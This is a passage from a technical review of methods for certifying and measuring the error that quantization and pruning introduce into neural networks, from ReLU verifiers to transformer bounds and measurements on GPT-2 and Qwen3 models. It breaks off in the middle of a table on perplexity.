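The MNIST experiments used 30 images. Each certificate covers every image that differs from one of these by at most 3 grey levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. For each network and number of bits, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove five limits, ranging from 1 to 8, on the error in the predicted class's score for each image, which makes 150 tasks. The table shows the average width of the error interval, computed first by subtracting separately computed output intervals and then by symbolic difference propagation.

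| Hidden layers | Parameters | 4 bits, separate | 4 bits, difference | 8 bits, separate | 8 bits, difference | Tasks proved by difference, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 79,500 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 47.8 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 669,700 | 22.7 | 11.1 | 32.4 | 2.4 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 140.4 | 50.3 | 226.1 | 6.2 | 27 |

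Going from 4 to 8 bits shrinks the quantization error but widens the separately computed intervals, because their width mainly reflects the range of inputs, as in the example with w′ = w. The difference intervals narrow by a factor of 3 to 8, and on the largest network at 8 bits they are 36 times narrower than the separate ones. At 4 bits, however, the difference intervals for that network have an average width of 50, and QEBVerif proved only 1 of the 150 tasks by propagation.

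The size of the input region affects the width even more than the number of bits does. For the largest network at 8 bits, the average width is 6.2 when inputs can change by up to 3 grey levels, 263 for up to 6, and 2,666 for up to 10. The networks and their weight errors are the same in all three cases. At 10 grey levels, simple subtraction gives a slightly smaller average width of 2,218.

The other benchmark was ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove limits from 0.05 to 0.4. With 8-bit weights and the smallest input region, symbolic propagation proved the limit in 24 of 25 tasks, with an average width of 0.01. In the largest region it proved the limit in 5, and the width was about 210.

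With 4-bit weights, the symbolic method failed on all 25 tasks, even in the smallest region. Its bounds had an average width of 146, while subtracting the separate intervals gave 0.7 and proved 15 tasks. Each layer adds a large rounding error at 4 bits, and the later layers magnify it. The quantized activations can't leave their grid, whose largest value is 3.75, and this limit helps keep the separate intervals narrow.

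Zhang and colleagues then ran the full procedure, including the solver, on 2,700 tasks from ACAS Xu and the four smaller MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per task. Symbolic difference propagation alone settled 60.19% of them. Adding the solver raised this to 85.67%, and giving the solver the difference intervals as extra constraints raised it to 88.59%. About 300 tasks were still unsettled after an hour.

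They left the largest network, with 4,890 neurons, out of this experiment to save time and computing power, so the largest network they tested with the exact solver has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The largest network certified by propagation has about 4 million parameters, and Qwen3-32B has about 8,000 times as many.

Better engineering may shorten the solver's running time, but deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm can rule out counterexamples in polynomial time for every pair of networks.

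### Zonotopes for quantized activations

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) avoid the exact solver and try to get tighter results from a single pass. This is difficult because a quantized neuron rounds its input to a whole number and clips the result to between 0 and some maximum C, instead of applying ReLU. Its graph is therefore a staircase with a flat section at each end.

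Debbas and colleagues enclose the staircase graph of rounding and clipping between two parallel lines and prove that no narrower strip would be sound. This takes one noise symbol, whereas approximating the two operations separately would take one for each. Suppose the input to a neuron is between 1.2 and 3.4 and the clipping bound C is larger than 3.4. The output is then within 0.5 of the input, which allows values from 0.7 to 3.9, but the neuron can output only 1, 2 or 3. A constrained zonotope removes the excess by adding the conditions that the output is at least 1 and at most 3. Finding the final range then requires linear programming, whereas a plain zonotope needs only a sum.

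The experiments compared both kinds of certificate with QEBVerif's symbolic propagation on ten ACAS Xu networks. They used 6, 8 and 10 bits and five sizes of input region around one point, for 150 cases in all. A radius of 3 means each input can move by up to 3/256 of a unit.

| Radius | Width, plain zonotope | Width, constrained zonotope | Width, QEBVerif symbolic | Time, constrained | Time, QEBVerif symbolic |
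|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 0.09 s | 0.42 s |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 0.17 s | 0.49 s |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 0.41 s | 0.61 s |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 0.54 s | 0.64 s |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 0.69 s | 0.66 s |

Constrained zonotopes cut the average width by roughly 70% to 85% at the two smallest radii, but QEBVerif is tighter from radius 13 onwards. The plain zonotope is also tighter than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii. It takes a few thousandths of a second, which makes it nearly 300 times as fast on average as QEBVerif's symbolic propagation.

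The improvement depends strongly on the number of bits. At radius 6, the constrained zonotope's width is 5.1 against 34.3 with 6 bits, 5.1 against 7.6 with 8 bits, and 3.7 against 2.8 with 10 bits. Nearly all of the average improvement at that radius comes from the 6-bit networks.

At radius 19, the widths from both kinds of zonotope vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding step is 16 times as large at 6 bits, so most of the width comes from something other than quantization. The likely cause is that Debbas and colleagues propagate the two networks separately and subtract at the end. Giving both networks the same input symbols left the average width almost unchanged (361.18 instead of 361.11 for plain zonotopes). Most of the slack probably comes from the symbols that each network acquires at its own neurons, as in the comparison of two identical copies. Tracking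 the difference directly, as QEBVerif does, would address this, and QEBVerif's widths do continue to shrink with more bits at this radius.

The study doesn't include QEBVerif's exact solver, so it compares only the fast parts of the two approaches. The largest network in the study has 300 hidden neurons.

### Pruned networks and matching answers

Difference propagation doesn't depend on how the second network was produced, and *ReluDiff* lists pruning and retraining among its uses. The calculation for pruning is simpler than QEBVerif's because pruning doesn't round the activations. If whole neurons are removed, the layers no longer match in size, but adding rows of zeros can make them match again.

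The certified regions of Weng and colleagues also apply to pruning, but only to weights no larger than the certified ε. If the weights are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the MNIST certificate allows pruning about 8% of the weights in layer 10 and 0.002% of those in layer 7. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* covers both quantization and pruning with a single optimization problem that minimizes a provable limit on the worst-case error. According to Zhang and colleagues, that method has handled only tiny networks, with one input, one output and up to four hidden layers of ten neurons.

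Teuber and colleagues designed VeryDiff with pruned networks in mind. The tool propagates three zonotopes, one for each of the two networks and one for the difference between them. The zonotopes share noise symbols, so VeryDiff can use the bounds on the individual networks to tighten the bounds on the difference. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it had a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

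Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking the difference between two networks helps to prove that they produce similar scores, but not that they always choose the same class. They argue that this holds for any way of representing the sets. The margin condition suggests this is because a large input region usually contains points where the original network's top two scores are equal, and at those points even a tiny difference between the networks can change the chosen class.

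VeryDiff requires the two networks to agree only on inputs where the original is confident, and it defines confidence using a linear relaxation of softmax. Under this requirement, it certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN. If the top class has probability p, no other class can have more than 1 − p, so the top score before softmax leads by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). At 99% confidence the lead is at least 4.6, so a proven limit just under 2.3 on the change in every score guarantees the same answer for all inputs in the region with at least that confidence.

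## Certificates computed for transformers

The tools in the previous section track sets of values through matrix multiplications and ReLU. Attention adds two operations that are harder to bound: the product of queries and keys, which are both uncertain, and the softmax, which makes each attention weight depend on every score. Tools for both operations have existed since 2020, but researchers have used them mainly to certify small classifiers against changes to the input. Errors in the model's weights would make the bounds even harder to compute.

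### Why products are harder than ReLU

A ReLU neuron has one uncertain input and a graph made of two straight lines, so a narrow strip encloses it, whereas an attention score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. Suppose a query and a key each have 64 entries of size 1, and each entry is uncertain by 0.1. The largest possible product is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so each product can change by up to 0.21. After division by √64 = 8, the score can change by up to 64 × 0.21 / 8 = 1.68. The gap between two tokens' scores can change by at most twice that, 3.36, so the ratio of their attention shares can change by at most a factor of e^3.36, or about 29. If the errors had random signs, they would typically change a score by only about 0.14.

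Whether the shares can change that much depends on the keys. Suppose the query and the keys of two tokens consist entirely of 1s. Both scores are 8, and each can lie anywhere from 6.48 to 9.68. Both scores use the same query, so a change in the query moves them in the same direction. The largest possible gap between them is therefore 64 × 1.1 × 0.2 / 8 = 1.76, which is a factor of 5.8. Interval arithmetic has the dependency problem here too. It treats the two ranges as unrelated, so it allows a gap of 3.2, which is a factor of about 25.

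### Enclosing a product

The first verification method for transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on every number in the network, each written as a linear function of the inputs. To bound a product xy, let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives

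xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The same argument with u_y − y in place of y − l_y gives

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The graph of xy is a saddle-shaped surface, and each of these bounds is a plane that touches it along two edges. The slack is largest at a corner, where it equals the product of the widths of the two ranges. If x and y are both between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest slack is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Doubling both widths quadruples the slack, so the bounds on products loosen quickly as the ranges widen from layer to layer.

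A zonotope handles the same product by multiplying out the noise symbols:

(1 + 0.1ε₁)(1 + 0.1ε₂) = 1 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.01ε₁ε₂.

A zonotope can't contain a product of symbols, so the tool replaces the last term with 0.01ε₃, where ε₃ is a new symbol. Both methods account for the query that the two scores in the example share, and both give the exact value of the largest gap between the scores, 1.76.

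Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the planes. Shi and colleagues' upper plane, a, has a counterpart, b = l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y, which touches the surface along the other two edges. The minimum of a and b is a tighter bound than either plane, but it is not linear. Liu and colleagues write it as a − ReLU(a − b) so that they can apply existing methods for bounding ReLU. The result is a weighted average of the planes, (1 − α)a + αb, which equals the older bound when α = 0.

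They choose α in two ways. The optimizing version adjusts every α by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The quick version sets α to 0 or 1 depending on whether the range of a − b extends further below or above zero. But the paper's formulas imply that this range always extends equally far in both directions, so the rule as written never prefers either plane, and the choice must depend on details of the software.

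### Enclosing softmax

Shi and colleagues break softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication, and bound each step separately. Bounding the steps separately can lose the fact that the shares add up to one. In the example, each of two tied tokens can end up with a share from 0.15 to 0.85. A tool that tracks only these ranges has to allow both shares to be 0.85 at once. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, but the tool's range for it is 2.9 to 17.1.

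Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, address this in DeepT, a zonotope-based tool, by constraining the shares to sum to one. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) instead derives curved bounds for softmax as a whole and takes tangent planes to them. These bounds verified considerably more cases than the older linear bounds on small attention networks for handwritten digits and on a text classifier. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, enclose softmax with polynomials, which can follow its curve over a wider range. They tested this on control systems and small classifiers.

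*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the architecture, replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function whose outputs also sum to one. A solver can then find exactly, without any relaxation, the smallest input change that alters the model's answer. The models in the paper were small and warned drivers when a car was about to leave its lane.

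### Certified radii for text classifiers

The usual test for these tools is a sentiment classifier, which labels a sentence as positive or negative. The certified radius is the largest distance a word's vector can move while the label provably stays the same. Shi and colleagues used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Their main models had a width of 256 and one to three layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The table shows the average certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance, when one word changes. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that flips the label.

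| Dataset | Layers | Interval arithmetic | Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval arithmetic, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred with each extra layer. The linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp their radius still shrinks almost sevenfold from one layer to three, while the nearest substitute word that changes the prediction stays about equally far away. This suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds rather than less robust models. In a timing test on models a quarter as wide, one calculation took about 25 seconds on a single GPU. Shi and colleagues left out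 large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certified average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method. They also certified long sentences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Liu and colleagues tested models with one, two, three and six layers and a width of 512, along with TinyBERT, a compact pretrained four-layer model. With one layer, their bounds were about as good as those of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times larger with the quick version and up to 3.6 times larger with the optimizing version. The optimizing version improved the radius for TinyBERT by a factor of up to about 2.7. Finding the radius for a six-layer SST model took an average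 of 11 seconds with the older method, 13 seconds with the quick version and 974 seconds with the optimizing version. For TinyBERT on the same dataset, the times were 4, 5 and 281 seconds.

These factors are for the best cases, relative to the 2020 method. Liu and colleagues did not compare their tool with DeepT, so it is unclear which is tighter. They also ran a small test on the three-layer SST model, comparing the provable margin against a label flip at a fixed radius. Optimizing the planes improved this margin by an average of 0.5%, the 2023 softmax bounds by 1.2%, and both together by 1.6%.

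All these certificates cover changes to the input of a small classifier, usually to a single word, whereas compression changes the vectors of all the tokens. Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from LayerNorm, because it makes the bounds much looser. A certificate for an ordinary language model would have to cover that division and compare tens of thousands of logits instead of two. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) certifies classifiers with the decoder-only design that language models use against inserted, deleted and substituted words, but only for a single layer.

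### How loose the bounds are on GPT-2 Small

A small certified radius could mean that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) distinguishes these cases for individual attention heads, and shows that softmax is not the main obstacle to finding the exact worst case. If each score has a known range and the values are fixed, the exact worst case can be found by sorting the tokens by value. In the worst case, some group of tokens at the top of the list have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest, so n tokens leave only n + 1 candidates to check. The exact worst case is also easy to compute if the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary.

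The difficulty comes from multiplying an uncertain query by uncertain keys. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is then NP-hard, even with two tokens whose entries vary independently within ranges. Once the width of a score's range passes a threshold somewhere between 1.12 and 2, no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P = NP. In the example with 64 entries, the score's range was 3.2 wide. The theorem is about the hardest cases, so the heads of a trained model may be easier to bound.

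Ataei therefore tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on five short texts. Every token vector entering a head could move in any direction by a given percentage of its length. The table shows how much each method overestimated the largest output, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest outputs. CROWN is the linear-bound method that Shi and colleagues adapted. The last column shows the results of a new method that couples the scores and the values in one optimization problem.

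| Change in each token vector | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.098 |

CROWN is accurate for tiny changes, but for changes of 1% its error is more than twice the output's range. Ataei's method is 22 times tighter than CROWN at that size in the median case, but it took 22 seconds per head for a five-token text and 382 seconds for a thirteen-token text. CROWN took about 0.01 seconds for five tokens. A 1% change is still much smaller than the 9.5% weight error of the four-bit Qwen3-32B, although the two aren't directly comparable.

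The experiment also shows why linear bounds deteriorate. CROWN bounds one operation at a time and allows for the worst input to each, although no single input is worst for all of them. For example, LayerNorm calculates the variance of a vector's 768 entries. A small change to the vector could fall almost entirely on any one entry, but not on all of them at once. A bound that treats the entries separately must allow for nearly the full change in every entry, which makes its estimate of the curved part of the variance (what is left after subtracting the best linear approximation) 767 times too large.

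Ataei's theory predicts that such methods overestimate the curved part by a median factor of 140 for a whole block of GPT-2. At changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted. Ataei leaves certificates for several layers to future work.

### What uncertain weights would add

When only the input is uncertain, zonotopes and linear bounds handle multiplication by a weight matrix exactly. If the weights are uncertain too, each of these multiplications becomes a product of two uncertain quantities and needs the same relaxation as a query times a key. New uncertainty also enters at every layer instead of only at the input.

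Giving each weight its own noise symbol would preserve all the dependencies, but GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights. Near the end of the network, each of the 768 entries of a token's vector depends on nearly all of those weights. One token's vector would therefore need about 95 billion coefficients, which would take up 380 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

A tool could save memory by merging the errors in each row of a matrix into one symbol, using the same limit as Weng and colleagues for a single changed layer. GPT-2 Small would then need 6,912 new symbols per token for each pair of blocks, or about 83,000 per token in total. But merging discards the dependency between errors. Two tokens with the same input vector get exactly the same error in their keys, so their attention scores stay equal. Merged symbols allow the two errors to differ, so the bound has to include cases where attention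 shifts from one token to the other. Merging also assumes the worst combination of signs within each row, and the calculation with 4,096 weights showed how much this loosens the bound.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, the software library Ataei used to run CROWN. The library calculates linear bounds for general networks, including transformers, when inputs or weights are uncertain. Xu and colleagues trained transformers with certificates against word substitutions. In a separate experiment, they trained a small feed-forward network whose loss provably changes little when its weights move slightly. Neither result is a certificate for a transformer with uncertain weights.

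A certificate must treat the weights as uncertain only if it covers every possible rounding. Once quantization or pruning has fixed ΔW, a tool could track the difference between the original and compressed models, as QEBVerif does for ReLU networks. The number of noise symbols would depend on the inputs and the relaxations, not on the number of weights. But the change in an attention score would still consist of products of uncertain quantities, as in the bound for a single attention layer, and the relaxations would still loosen with depth.

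None of the transformer tools described here has been extended in this way. Their developers have not published a sound certificate that compares a transformer with its quantized or pruned version from input to logits, even for a one-layer model.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues do bound the effect of changing a transformer's weights, but as a step towards proving lower limits on its accuracy. Their transformers are very small, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, and their task is to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so running the model on all of them is one valid proof. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the model works.

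In these models, the table of all possible scores is a product of four matrices: the token vectors, the query matrix, the key matrix and the token vectors again. Much of this product follows a simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores, whatever the query is. A proof can replace the product with that pattern and bound the remainder. If the pattern favours the correct number by more than the remainder could offset, the proof covers many inputs at once. The remainder plays the same role as ΔW because it is the difference between the original weights and a simpler substitute.

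The remainders accumulate much as weight errors do in the perturbation lemma. Suppose each of the four matrices is a simple part plus a remainder with at most 10% of that part's norm. Their product expands into one product of simple parts and 15 products that each contain at least one remainder. If nothing cancels, those 15 can add up to 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46%, of the product of the simple parts' norms. If a second layer then received queries and keys that were each off by 46%, its scores could be off by 1.46² − 1, or 113%, before counting the remainders of its own matrices.

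Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, though proofs based on a more faithful account of the model gave tighter ones. They identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle to larger models. When errors have no recognizable pattern, a short proof usually has to assume the worst direction for each one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later used the approach in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* on networks that learn to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, but those networks have a single hidden layer and no attention.

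## Measurements of compression error in real language models

Even without a certificate for a whole compressed transformer, one can measure its error on particular texts. These measurements do not guarantee anything about other texts, but they show how far typical errors are from a worst-case bound and whether any errors come close to the worst case.

### Pruning bounds checked in Lean

Basu (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, gives proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The central proof is of the one-matrix bound, ‖ΔW x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, applied to pruning. Basu also compressed the matrices of GPT-2 Small in many ways, recorded the actual error and the bound at every matrix during each run, and found no violations in more than 14,000 configurations.

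Zero violations were expected because the inequality is proven for every matrix and every vector. A violation would have meant a bug in the code. Each check gives the same x to both versions of a matrix, so it leaves out the inherited error W(x̂ − x), which is what makes deep networks hard to bound. Basu therefore goes too far in taking the result as confirmation that the bounds remain conservative inside the full nonlinear model.

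Lean also checked some conditional statements about depth. One is that if every layer multiplies the error it receives by at most ρ < 1 and adds at most c, the total error after n layers is at most c(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ). The value of ρ comes from experiments, not from the proof. Basu reports that the resulting bound is 23 times tighter than adding up the layers' errors. The largest ρ measured in GPT-2 Small, 0.96, would explain little of that, since over 12 layers it only lowers the total from 12c to 9.7c.

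### Relative error from layer to layer

Let h be the residual stream after some layer (here, an attention block plus a feed-forward block) and e the error in it. Basu tracks the squared relative error, V = ‖e‖²/‖h‖², and ρ is V after a layer divided by V before it. Because V is squared relative error, a ρ of 0.25 means the relative error halved, and a ρ of 2.05 means it grew by 43%. Relative error is sensible to track because the final normalization shrinks an error more when the stream has a larger norm.

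Basu measured ρ by adding a small disturbance to the input token vectors and tracking it through the unmodified model, so ρ describes only how a layer amplifies or shrinks an error already present in its input. In GPT-2 Small, the relative error shrank at all 11 transitions between layers. It shrank less consistently in the larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, it shrank at 21 of 23 transitions, but ρ was 2.05 at the last layer. In Qwen3-8B, it shrank at 18 of 35 transitions, and the largest ρ was 1.33.

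This shrinking is surprising because the individual blocks are so sensitive. Basu estimated the operator norm of their Jacobians, including the normalization, at about 300 to 13,000. If all 24 blocks of GPT-2 Small had a norm of 300, a bound that multiplies factors of 1 + 300 would allow an error to grow 3 × 10⁵⁹-fold. The table shows how the disturbance changed in five layers of that model, with the published squared ratios converted to ratios of lengths. Layer numbering starts at 0.

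| Layer | Growth of the stream | Growth of the error | Change in relative error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 11.1 | × 5.5 | × 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | × 1.15 | × 0.88 | × 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 5 | × 1.10 | × 1.07 | × 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 10 | × 1.45 | × 1.20 | × 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 11 | × 2.15 | × 1.68 | × 0.78 | 0.61 |

In four of the five layers, the error grew, but the stream grew faster, so the error became a smaller part of it. This effect was strongest in layer 0, where token vectors start out short and the layer adds an output about ten times as long. The theorem for the whole transformer had to assume that the stream reaches a certain length, and in these measurements growth of that kind reduces the relative error.

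The other part of the explanation is that the error grew little to begin with. A disturbance that wasn't chosen to lie along a block's most sensitive direction has only a small component in that direction, just as the rounding errors in the row of 4,096 weights mostly cancelled for typical inputs.

ρ compares one disturbed run with one undisturbed run, and the comparison between models uses 512 tokens of text. A different text, or a disturbance in the most sensitive direction, could give a much larger value. ρ is therefore not a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the measured values over all layers doesn't produce a bound.

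Basu tries to narrow this gap with a condition under which ρ is provably below 1. If a block can amplify an error by at most L, the condition in effect requires the block to lengthen the stream by a factor of more than 1 + L. With L = 300, a single block would have to make the stream over 301 times longer, but the largest growth in the table is 11-fold over two blocks. The condition could be met only if L were replaced by the amplification measured in an experiment, and the conclusion would then again apply only to that experiment.

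### New error and inherited error

Quantization adds error at every layer as well as passing it on. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured the two parts separately. For each block they ran the quantized block on the original input, which isolates the new error, and the original block on the quantized model's input, which isolates the inherited error. With R for the squared relative error, they summarize a block as

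R after ≈ G · (R before) + Q,

where Q is the new error and the gain G is the factor by which the block changes the inherited error. This has the form of the error recursion, but with measured quantities in place of limits.

They applied it to five Qwen3 models, quantized to three bits with GPTQ, on encyclopedia text, commonsense questions and school mathematics problems. In the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, G stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network. In the larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, G was mostly close to 1, with isolated peaks. Inherited error made up the largest share of the total at every depth. The larger models also tended to add less new error. Both advantages show in their benchmark results. The next table shows how much of its accuracy above random guessing each model kept.

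| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Real totals stay small in large part because errors in unrelated directions combine by adding their squares, as the formula does. If 36 blocks each add a relative error of 1% and every gain is 1, the total is √36 × 1% = 6%. The worst-case recursion gives 36% because it assumes all the errors point the same way.

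When Zhou and colleagues put the measured G and Q back into the formula, it closely reproduced the observed error on all three kinds of text. Some agreement was expected because G was calculated from the same runs, but the close match shows that the omitted terms, which depend on whether new and inherited errors align, are usually small. The gains are calculated from total squared errors over all coordinates of the stream, which a few very large coordinates can dominate. When Zhou and colleagues used a similar total to predict which of two models of different size would lose less accuracy, it was right 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. Summaries based on typical coordinates were right in nearly 90% of cases.

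They also split the new error at each row of a matrix into parts. One part is the size of the row's weight error relative to the row itself, which can be calculated from the weights alone. Another measures how strongly the inputs point along the weight error, which depends on the text. An input that points exactly along the weight error, as a worst-case bound assumes, produces an error 64 times larger than inputs spread evenly over 4,096 directions. Of the three kinds of text, the mathematics problems produced inputs that aligned most with the weight errors, so the same ΔW caused larger errors there.

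Chen and colleagues studied why inherited error grows so slowly. They quantized Qwen3-32B twice, once with its trained weights and once with random ones. The relative weight errors were nearly identical, yet the error in the final residual stream was 5.5 times larger in the random model, so something learned in training must limit the error's growth.

The opposition between new and inherited errors described earlier is part of the explanation. Over the whole network, it cancelled 63.4% of the increase in squared relative error that would otherwise have occurred, and growth of the residual stream cancelled another 18.4%. An experiment on blocks 17 to 48 tested whether the opposition matters. Turning each block's contribution to the error at right angles to the inherited error, while keeping its length the same, almost tripled the final relative error. Reversing the contribution wherever it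 had opposed the inherited error made the final error 8.4 times as large.

Almost all of the opposition comes from how a block responds to error in its input, rather than from its own rounded weights. This fits with the small leftover terms in the other study, where the gain G already includes that response.

The Qwen3-32B result fits less well with Basu's emphasis on stream growth, which was the smaller of the two effects in that model. The difference may come partly from the experiments, since one followed a single disturbance from the input and the other followed errors that build up through the model. Basu's measurements also show a little of the other effect. In layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, the error became 12% shorter, which a growing stream can't explain.

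These averages leave out the worst positions. Chen and colleagues excluded about 0.28% of tokens, or one in 360, from their analysis of error growth because the length of the quantized model's residual stream at those positions was too far from the original's. They examined these positions separately, and some, but not all, produced badly wrong outputs. A text of 1,000 tokens would contain about three such positions. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of typical behaviour, but a guarantee would have to cover them.

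### From the last block to the logits

At the end of Qwen3-32B, the error in the residual stream was still around 15% to 25% of the stream's length. Most of this error was a change in the stream's direction. After the final normalization, the vector passed to the output matrix was rotated by 12.5 degrees on average.

A logit depends on the angle between this vector and the token's row in the output matrix. Chen and colleagues found that this angle changed by only 0.16 degrees on average, about 79 times less than the 12.5 degrees the vector itself turned. The change is again small because of the number of dimensions: the vector has 5,120 entries, so it can turn in thousands of independent directions, and only one of them leads straight towards a given row. If the vector is equally likely to turn in any direction, the angle should change by about 90 times less than the vector turns, on average,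 which is close to the measured value. If the vector turned directly towards one row, the angle to that row would change by the full 12.5 degrees.

The worst case for a single token is therefore about 90 times the average, similar to the factor of 111 in the row of 4,096 weights. But the assumption of a random direction is an approximation, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis.

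### A measured constant in a worst-case formula

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) combines the two approaches for errors that don't come from compression, taking the formula from a proof and the amplification from an experiment. NanoZK is a system that lets an AI provider prove cryptographically that it ran the model it advertised. To make the cryptographic proofs feasible, it replaces softmax, GELU and the inverse square root in normalization with lookup tables, each of which introduces a small error. The weights stay the same, but the errors pass through the layers just as compression errors do.

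Wang bounds the error added by each layer at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and reports a measured Lipschitz constant of about 1.05 for the blocks of GPT-2 Small. An early error can therefore grow by a factor of 1.05¹², or about 1.8, over 12 layers. The usual sum gives a limit of 3.5 × 10⁻³ on the final error, which is somewhat loose because the stated inputs give about 2.7 × 10⁻³. The same formula gives about 10²⁶ if the constant is 301, a value from the low end of Basu's sensitivities.

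The small figure is a plausible estimate but no longer a guarantee. The formula is valid if no input makes any block amplify an error by a factor of more than 1.05, and an experiment can't prove that no such input exists. Basu's measurements on the same model suggest that such inputs may not be hard to find, since the disturbance grew 5.5-fold in the first layer and 1.7-fold in the last. These factors aren't strictly comparable with the 1.05, because one measurement uses Euclidean length and the other uses the largest entry.

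Wang compared the limit with the actual error. The median error over 1,000 sequences stayed below 4 × 10⁻³ at the final layer, but up to half of the sequences may have had larger errors.

NanoZK's cryptographic argument does not rely on the error estimate, and its lookup tables changed the quality of the model's predictions by less than 0.01%. But the estimate can't certify the error for every input, since its small size depends on one number that has not been proved.

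### When compression ruins a model

So far the measurements make the worst case look like a mathematical curiosity. Basu also found compressions that destroyed the model on ordinary text.

The damage raises the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 23 means that the model did as well as if it had guessed evenly among 23 tokens each time. Guessing evenly among all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000.

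GPT-2 Small had a perplexity of 23 before compression. Basu compressed a single matrix, W_up in the first feed-forward block, and perplexity rose to about 460,000. That is far worse than guessing, so the model must have put high probability on wrong tokens. This drastic compression kept the largest 5% of the weights and then reduced the result to rank 32, which limited the matrix's outputs to 32 independent directions, down from 768. The table shows milder and harsher versions, applied either to this matrix or to the corresponding one in layer 3.

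| Weights kept | Rank | Perplexity, layer 0 compressed | Perplexity, layer 3 compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 256 | 36 | 28 |
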